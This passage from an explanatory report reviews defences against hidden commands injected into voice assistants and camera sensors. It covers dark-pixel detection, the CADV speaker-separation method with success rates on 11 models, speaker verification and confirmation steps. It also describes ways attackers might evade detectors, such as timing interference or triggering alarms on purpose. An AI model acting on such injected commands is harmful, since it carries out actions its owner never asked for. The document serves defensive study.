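where θ is the alarm threshold, δ is how much the interference raises a dark pixel's value and r is the number of rows the attacker changes. N(x) is the probability that normal noise stays at or below x. If an attack has a 90% chance of going unnoticed in one row, its chance of going unnoticed in 50 rows is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

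This guarantee assumes that the rows are roughly independent. But interference can affect many rows similarly, so an attack that is too weak to detect in one row may also be too weak to detect in the next. The chance of escaping detection then falls much more slowly than the formula predicts.

The guarantee also assumes that any interference that changes the picture raises the value of the dark pixels. An attacker might avoid raising that value by pausing the interference whenever the sensor reads those pixels. This would be difficult, because the sensor reads a row roughly every 17 microseconds and exposes some rows while it reads others. The shortest bursts in the tests lasted 6.7 milliseconds, which spans hundreds of rows, so the experiments do not show whether such precise timing is possible.

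The team similarly assumes that errors in successive pictures are independent. Raising the 2.7% error rate to the 30th power gives a chance of about 1 in 10⁴⁷ that an attack goes unnoticed for a full second. A steady attack affects each picture in nearly the same way, so the real chance could be far higher.

At a false-alarm rate of 2.7% per picture, a camera taking 30 pictures a second would raise almost one false alarm a second. Responding only after several alarms in a row would remove most of these, but not those with a lasting cause, such as an ageing sensor whose noise has increased.

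### Checking who is speaking

Filters and trace detectors cannot stop a hidden command that arrives as ordinary audible sound, such as a whisper or a sentence in a foreign language. Liu, Li and colleagues developed CADV (Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification) for cases in which someone plays a hidden command while the user is talking. It works in three steps:

1. A model separates the recording into the main voice and any second voice.
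2. Another model compares the two voices to judge whether they belong to different people.
3. A speech recogniser transcribes the second voice to check that it contains meaningful words, not just a laugh or a cough.

CADV blocks the recording only if a second voice in it belongs to someone else and says something meaningful. It does not need a sample of the owner's voice, so it also works for guests. The table shows how often, on average, the 11 models in the study followed the hidden command.

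| Hidden command | Without CADV | With CADV |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 82% | 34% |
| Other high frequencies | 71% | 2% |
| Speech broken into pulses | 76% | 25% |
| Foreign language | 72% | 29% |
| Noise-like texture | 49% | 6% |
| Average of all ten attacks | 49% | 14% |

CADV detected up to 96% of attacks, depending on the attack. It worked better than written instructions telling the model how to handle suspicious commands, probably because a model that receives only the mixed sound cannot tell who said what.

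CADV's main drawback is false alarms around other people. It blocked none of 200 normal requests with background sound from a public station and 0.5% with street traffic, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm the request in such cases. However, users who have to confirm a third of their requests, as in the meeting, may soon start saying yes without listening.

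CADV is also less reliable if the attacker plays a recording or a good copy of the user's voice. It has nothing to compare if the hidden command plays while nobody is talking, as in most of the attacks on older voice assistants.

Speaker verification, which compares a voice with a stored sample of the owner's, could block some injected voice commands if assistants applied it to every command, not just the wake phrase. It would help most against an attacker who broadcasts one command to many strangers' devices, since a single voice cannot match all their owners. It would offer much less protection to a specific target, because voice-copying software may need only a few seconds of that person's speech.

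Some systems check instead whether a person is physically speaking. VocalPrint uses radar to detect vibrations in the speaker's throat, and another system uses a microphone worn against the throat. A copied voice played through a loudspeaker would not produce those vibrations. According to Ning, Wang and Tang, both systems stop more than 90% of attacks, but few people would wear a throat microphone for everyday commands.

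### Comparing several sensors

A device with several microphones can compare when a sound reaches each one. A system called EarArray uses these timing differences to detect ultrasonic commands, and many smart speakers already have enough microphones for it.

Duplicating an image sensor is harder because two cameras never produce exactly the same picture, and small differences in their wiring can look like an attack. Partly for this reason, Zhang, Yang and colleagues chose dark pixels, which provide a reference inside the same sensor.

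Sensors of the same kind often share the same weakness. An ultrasonic command can reach every microphone on a smart speaker, and an infrared lamp can affect every unfiltered camera that faces it. A different kind of sensor gives more independent evidence. For example, a lidar would not mistake an infrared lamp for a red traffic light, but it also cannot read the colour of a real traffic light.

The system also needs a rule for what to do when its sensors disagree. The Tesla in the 2021 tests gave no warning after losing two of its three forward-facing cameras. A safer design would rely less on the third camera after such a loss. A map could also reveal a false speed limit, but maps are often out of date around roadworks and on new roads.

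An attacker can exploit any detector by triggering it deliberately. Many software defences against ultrasonic commands switch off the voice assistant when they detect an attack, so an attacker could disable the assistant by playing a signal that the detector recognises, even if the command itself would have failed. In a car, the consequences could be worse, because sudden braking or the loss of a camera can be dangerous. It is safer for the car to respond by relying less on the affected sensor, and to slow down gradually if it cannot drive safely without that sensor.

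### Limiting what a false command can do

Products can also reduce the damage from attacks they fail to detect. The most direct method is to ask for confirmation before a risky action, but a spoken "yes" is weak protection. The SurfingAttack team gave the "yes" inaudibly, the Echo in Portland mistook part of a conversation for one, and SafeBreach tricked users into agreeing to a question they had not heard.

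Confirmation works better when it uses something other than sound. An attacker cannot use a silent command to provide a fingerprint or type a PIN, and a message on the owner's phone can show exactly what the assistant is about to do. These checks make hands-free use less convenient, and some people with disabilities may find it difficult to touch a screen, so products could require them only for actions that are harmful or hard to undo, such as sending money, unlocking a door or sharing a location.

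Narrow permissions help even when the user notices nothing. If an assistant has no access to the front door, an attacker cannot use it to open the door. But permissions are harder to apply to sound than to images. When a user uploads an image with hidden text, the product can separate that text from the user's request and limit what it triggers. A hidden spoken command comes through the same microphone as the user's request, so the product may not be able to tell them apart.

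Logs can help people discover an attack or a fault afterwards, as the owner of the Meta glasses did. They are most useful if the device also sends a notification, since most owners never check their history. A sound recording is more useful to an investigator than a transcript, which does not preserve the low-frequency traces of an ultrasonic command. But storing every recording creates the privacy risk that led to the lawsuits against Amazon, Apple and Google. Storing only a few measurements of each recording, such as its energy below 50 Hz, might preserve some of the evidence without keeping the conversation.

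### What manufacturers have adopted

Manufacturers have adopted some measures that help against these attacks, often for other reasons. These include pulse fingerprinting in lidar, infrared filters on some car cameras, Google's 2019 decision to stop "OK Google" from unlocking phones, and Google's improved filtering in Gemini.

There is much less evidence that manufacturers have adopted defences designed specifically for injected signals. No manufacturer is publicly known to use MetaGuardian, CADV or dark-pixel detection. Zhang, Yang and colleagues say a leading image-sensor manufacturer and a major vendor in Asia have confirmed that their method is feasible to deploy. They do not name the companies, and neither is reported to have put the method into a product.

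A company could use trace detection without announcing it, but the 2025 tabletop tests suggest that at least some recent phones lack an effective version. Those phones carried out silent commands that should leave traces similar to those of ultrasound sent through the air.

Software is the only practical remedy that manufacturers can supply for devices already in use, since replacing microphones or adding infrared filters to cars already on the road would rarely be feasible. They could add trace detection or stricter confirmation through an update, and run demanding checks such as CADV on the servers that already process many requests. An update to a camera's built-in software could also add dark-pixel detection. None of these measures helps a device that no longer receives updates.

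As precautions, owners can turn off the assistant on a locked phone, require a PIN for door locks and disconnect services they do not use. Keeping a smart speaker where it cannot be seen through a window makes a laser attack much harder. Car owners have fewer options, because they usually can neither tell whether their cameras have infrared filters nor change how the car responds to a false sign.
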